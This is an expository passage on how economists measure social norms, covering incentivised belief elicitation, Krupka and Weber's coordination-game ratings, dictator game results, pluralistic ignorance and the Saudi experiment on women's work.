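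Suppose an analyst asks diners what percentage of others support the tray rule. Diners who answer 80% return their own trays 73% of the time, and diners who answer 40% return theirs 50% of the time. The log-odds of returning a tray differ by 1 between the two groups and q differs by 0.4, so k is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Stated acceptance probabilities helped in a similar way in the ultimatum game.

This calculation assumes that the two groups have the same tastes. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. A diner who likes returning trays may therefore report that more people support the rule, and the analyst would attribute part of the effect of her taste to the norm.

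The choice of question also matters. Many surveys ask whether a pre-school child suffers when the mother works. As Görges and Nosenzo point out, agreement could just reflect a shortage of good childcare. The answer also expresses the respondent's own belief rather than a normative expectation.

### An opinion, then a paid guess

Bicchieri and Xiao introduced a method with two steps, which Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, describe in a review:

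1. Participants read about a dictator game and say whether the dictator should split the money roughly equally. They earn nothing for this answer, since nobody can check it.
2. They guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if they are right.

The first step records people's own opinions and the second records their normative expectations, so a researcher can see whether people misjudge each other's opinions. Later versions cover several actions or use four ratings instead of yes and no. In some, different people answer the two questions.

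The method assumes that people answer the first question honestly and that the guessers expect them to. If 90% of participants say that dictators should share but only half of them believe it, a well-informed guesser who wants the money will answer 90%, because she is paid for guessing what others said. A yes-or-no question can also produce an apparent norm when people consider every option acceptable.

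### Matching other people's ratings

In Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), participants read about a choice and rate each option as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then pick one option at random and pay everyone who gave it the most common rating, so participants have a reason to report the rating they expect others to give rather than their own opinion.

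Participants are therefore playing a coordination game in which any rating could be an equilibrium. If everybody rated every option "very appropriate", they would all be paid and nobody would gain by answering differently. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm makes one rating stand out. They left out a neutral rating because it might have stood out for other reasons.

They define a norm as a profile that gives each available action a number N between −1 and 1. The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and N is the average of an action's ratings. Under this definition, two situations can have the same best action but differ in how bad the other actions are.

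### Ratings and choices in dictator games

Krupka and Weber collected ratings from 199 people for two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator has ten dollars and can give away any whole number of them. In the "bully" version, both players have five dollars, and the dictator can give or take up to five. Both versions allow the same final divisions.

| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard | Average rating, bully |
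|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $4, $6 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Participants rated the equal split best and keeping everything worst in both versions. But they rated the divisions in between much lower if the dictator had to take money to reach them. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split equally in the bully version, and that those who didn't would more often take everything.

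They tested this with 106 other people, who played one version or the other for real money. In their model, a dictator's utility from action a is

u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a),

where π is the money she keeps, and she chooses by the softmax rule. The estimates were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate" raises N by 2, so it is worth 2γ/β, or $5.66, to the average dictator. The table compares what dictators did with the choices that these two weights imply.

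| Recipient's final amount | Standard, actual | Standard, model | Bully, actual | Bully, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| $6 or more | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both predictions were right. The model also correctly predicts the direction of the main changes, but it predicts less than half their size. Equal splits rise by 7 percentage points in the model and by 18 in reality. This may be partly because the model gives everyone the same two weights.

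The ratings also help explain two puzzling results from other researchers' experiments. In one experiment, most dictators opted out of the game when this let them keep the ten dollars without the recipient ever hearing of it. Participants rated opting out at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping everything in the standard game. At the weights above, that difference is worth about $2. In List's game, participants rated giving nothing at −0.75 in the ordinary version but only −0.26 when the dictator could also take a dollar. This fits the earlier suggestion that the option to take makes giving nothing look respectable.

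Across all three sets of data, the estimated value of acting appropriately was about $5, though it was only $2.67 in List's game, where dictators had $5 to divide. Weights estimated from the $10 games predicted more fairness in List's game than dictators showed. The weights are therefore stable enough to predict how a change in the options will affect behaviour, but may not apply when the stakes differ.

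Participants were probably not rating what they expected people to do, because nearly everyone rated an equal split highest and few dictators chose it. Krupka and Weber also cite a study of tipping and punctuality in which foreign-born students' ratings differed depending on whether they had to match American students or people from their own country.

### Other ways to match

Participants could also earn the money by agreeing on something unrelated to norms, such as always choosing the rating furthest to the left. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by adding smiling and frowning faces to the scale, some of them much larger than others. Görges and Nosenzo report that the faces hardly affected the ratings where there was a clear norm. Where there was no clear norm, participants chose the conspicuous rating more often, but Charness and colleagues report that a second study failed to replicate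 this result.

Laws are a more realistic alternative. If participants rate driving just below and just above the speed limit, they could match each other's ratings by calling everything legal appropriate and everything illegal inappropriate. Lane and colleagues asked people about such cases using both methods, with four ratings in each, and got consistent results. The two-step method gives people no reason to coordinate, so this consistency suggests that participants weren't just using the law to match each other.

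It is also unclear which belief the matching game measures. A player who expects others to report what they think most people approve of should report what she believes they think, which is a belief about beliefs about beliefs. Lane and colleagues reply that players will probably settle on what most people approve of, because the instructions mention social appropriateness so often. That is plausible for familiar norms. But most tests of the method have used the dictator game, whose norms are unusually well known, so they provide less evidence about cases where an analyst doesn't know whether there is a norm.

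### Flattering answers and excuses

Someone who never wears a mask on the bus may excuse herself by saying that other people don't mind. Görges and Nosenzo cite evidence that people distort unpaid moral judgments in this way. An analyst who used such answers to explain her behaviour would mistake an effect of that behaviour for its cause.

Krupka and Weber avoided this problem by having one group rate the options and another choose among them. Payment can also help, because a convenient answer can then cost the rater money. In dictator games, paid and unpaid ratings were almost the same. Fallucchi and colleagues (2025) tested less familiar cases, including drug prices and a lost wallet, and Charness and colleagues report that payment improved the answers modestly and reduced bias where people had a selfish reason to answer wrongly. Payment is unlikely to help with excuses that people have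 come to believe.

Payment also can't make people honest about their own opinions in the first step of Bicchieri and Xiao's method. Aycinena and colleagues (2024) tested whether people gave answers that made them look good in that step, and found only a small effect that wasn't statistically significant. The risk of dishonest answers is greater with taboo subjects, where people have more to hide and know that others do too.

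### Several norms behind one average

An average rating can't distinguish a mild norm that everyone shares from a split between two camps. If every diner rates leaving a tray as somewhat inappropriate, the average is −1/3. It is also −1/3 if two thirds rate it very inappropriate and one third rate it very appropriate. The full distribution of ratings would distinguish the two cases, but the matching game rewards only the most common answer, so even diners who know about the smaller camp have an incentive to report the larger camp's view.

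In rural Kenya, Fromell and colleagues found that people on average considered it appropriate to share most of their wealth with other villagers. When the researchers sorted the individual ratings into clusters, they found that some people supported this norm and others supported the opposite one, that people should accumulate wealth. Supporters of sharing were older and poorer than supporters of accumulation.

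Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that even the full distribution of judgments for each action doesn't show which judgments the same people hold. Suppose half the diners approve of leaving a tray and half approve of clearing a stranger's. The same people may approve of both, or each half may approve of only one. In their *norm-drawing task*, participants therefore draw up to ten profiles, each with a rating for every option, and estimate how many people out of 100 hold each profile. The closer their estimates are to the average of everyone's, the better their chance of a prize.

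The 820 American participants drew four to five profiles on average, even for the dictator game, and no profile received more than 41 of the 100 people on average. Yet the combined ratings for the dictator game looked much like those from the matching game. Participants who drew just one norm punished other players more often and more severely than those who drew several. Panizza and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people who recognise several norms to resent a violation of any one of them less. But people who see only one norm may be less tolerant for other reasons, and inviting people to draw several norms may lead them to think of more.

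### Personal and social norms

A *personal norm* is someone's own view of what she ought to do, whatever others think. In the cafeteria model, it is part of her taste, t. In *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, Bašić and Verrina (2020) report an experiment covering four games. They found that personal norms, social norms and money together predicted people's choices well, and that the two kinds of norm were distinct. When they made participants more concerned about their image, social norms predicted choices better, and personal norms still predicted them.

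Without a separate measure of personal norms, Krupka and Weber's γ could partly reflect a private dislike of taking money. Dictators who disliked taking money would also avoid the options with low ratings, even if they didn't care what anyone else thought.

Measuring both people's views of what is right and their beliefs about what others think may not be enough to separate the two, because they have common sources. In a model in *Perceived Social Norms under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2026), each person starts from a shared idea of what is appropriate and receives a private impression. Suppose the shared idea is that dictators should give $4, one dictator's impression is $6, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her personal norm is then $5. She knows that others have had their own impressions, and her best estimate of their average view is $4.50, halfway between the shared idea and her own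 view.

In this model, people act only on what they think others consider appropriate. But until they learn more about others' views, that estimate is an exact function of their personal norm, so the personal norm would predict behaviour just as well. The false consensus effect would also appear, even though nobody is making a mistake. Information about other people's views would help separate the two predictors, because it changes what the dictator thinks others believe without changing her private impression.

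### Pluralistic ignorance

People can comply with a norm that hardly any of them support. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people privately hold one opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and so act against their own view.

Suppose only 10% of the diners in the norm population think people ought to return their trays, but each diner believes that 80% do. They return 73% of their trays, the same share as if 80% really did think so. The true level of support doesn't affect anyone's choice, so no record of trays can reveal the mistake. Reactions might not reveal it either. A diner may frown at an abandoned tray because she thinks the others expect her to.

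Telling the diners the truth would lower q to 0.1 and the return rate to 32%. A false announcement would have the same effect if they believed it, so the drop would show that their conduct depended on their expectations, but not that those expectations had been wrong. To learn whether they had been wrong, the analyst has to find out what the diners themselves think.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

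*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) combined such questions with an experiment. In a 2018 national survey of young married Saudi men, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands commonly have the final say on this, so one might infer that most of the men opposed their wives working outside the home.

The main experiment involved 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. They attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many in their group had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

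A random half of the men then learned the true number. Finally, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. In the control group, 23% chose the app, compared with 32% of those who had learned the true number. Among men who had underestimated support, the information raised sign-ups from 21% to about 33%. It made no difference to the rest.

The researchers phoned the men three to five months later. In the control group, 6% of wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had been interviewed for one. The figures were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among wives of men who had received the information. Employment also seemed to have risen, but the sample was too small to be sure.

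The effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start, which suggests that hearing that others approved changed the men's expectations rather than their own opinions. The experiment doesn't show whether the men respected their neighbours' views or only feared disapproval. Bursztyn and colleagues don't try to separate these motives, since they define social norms in terms of social sanctions and rewards.

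In a second experiment, a Saudi company offered about 300 women a one-day job as a survey interviewer, working from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of them first heard that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Hearing this raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%. Some women may have concluded that their own husbands would not object, which is different from believing that people in general approve.

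*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimation. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. A man may think that women should be allowed to work and still think less of a neighbour whose wife leaves small children at home, so one question can't show what people approve of in general.

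### Preference falsification

Ross and Wang (2025) argue in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that researchers often confuse pluralistic ignorance with *preference falsification*. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people are wrong about what others think. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's own views, usually to avoid disapproval.

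Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, since people who hear only insincere opinions will misjudge each other. But each can occur without the other. Students may overestimate how much their friends drink even though nobody claims that heavy drinking is good. Office workers may all praise the manager's tray rule in front of him while knowing that their colleagues hate it as much as they do.

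Misreported views are a particular problem for surveys. If most Saudi men had supported women working but denied it to the researchers, their answers would have matched their low guesses about other men's support, and the analyst would have seen no misperception. Alternatively, men who opposed it might have claimed to support it because they thought the researchers did.

Bursztyn and colleagues checked for both with a *list experiment* in their national survey. Some men said how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which. Others received the same list with the statement about women's work added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of men who agree with the added statement, without any man having to reveal his own answer. This estimate was 80%, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly. The men therefore seem to have been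 honest with the researchers, though perhaps not with their neighbours. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men had much larger misperceptions than the others. This lack of discussion may be enough to explain the misperceptions.

Ross and Wang suggest that norms held up by falsification tend to collapse suddenly, as support for the communist regimes of Eastern Europe did, while pluralistic ignorance usually fades slowly. They make an exception for when a credible source corrects everyone at once, as in the Saudi experiment. The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence of whether falsification or pluralistic ignorance sustained the norm.

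### Is a paid guess behaviour?

Behavioural data, as defined here, exclude reports of what people think. But someone who earns money for correctly guessing how many others said yes is placing a bet. Economists infer beliefs from bets and would normally count a bet as behaviour. Ross and Wang apply Dennett's intentional stance to what people say as well as to what they do, so they treat even an unpaid opinion as behaviour to interpret.

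The matching game is an even clearer case because nobody has to report an opinion. Players press one of four buttons and are paid according to which buttons the others press. If the researchers replaced the words on the buttons with four colours, the payoffs and equilibria would be the same, but the choices would reveal nothing about norms. The game is informative only because the players understand the words "socially appropriate" and use them to coordinate, and an analyst has to assume that they do.

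Some ordinary behaviour needs interpreting, just as reports do. For example, an analyst who doesn't know the language can't tell a rebuke from a greeting. The distinction between paid and unpaid reports isn't important either, since people rate dictators in dictator games in much the same way whether or not they are paid for their ratings.

In practice, a paid rating still differs from a returned tray. The rating exists only because a researcher asked for it, so an analyst won't find it in any record of ordinary lunches. It is also evidence of what people think the norm is, not of whether they follow it, since a diner could match everyone else's ratings and leave her own tray on the table.
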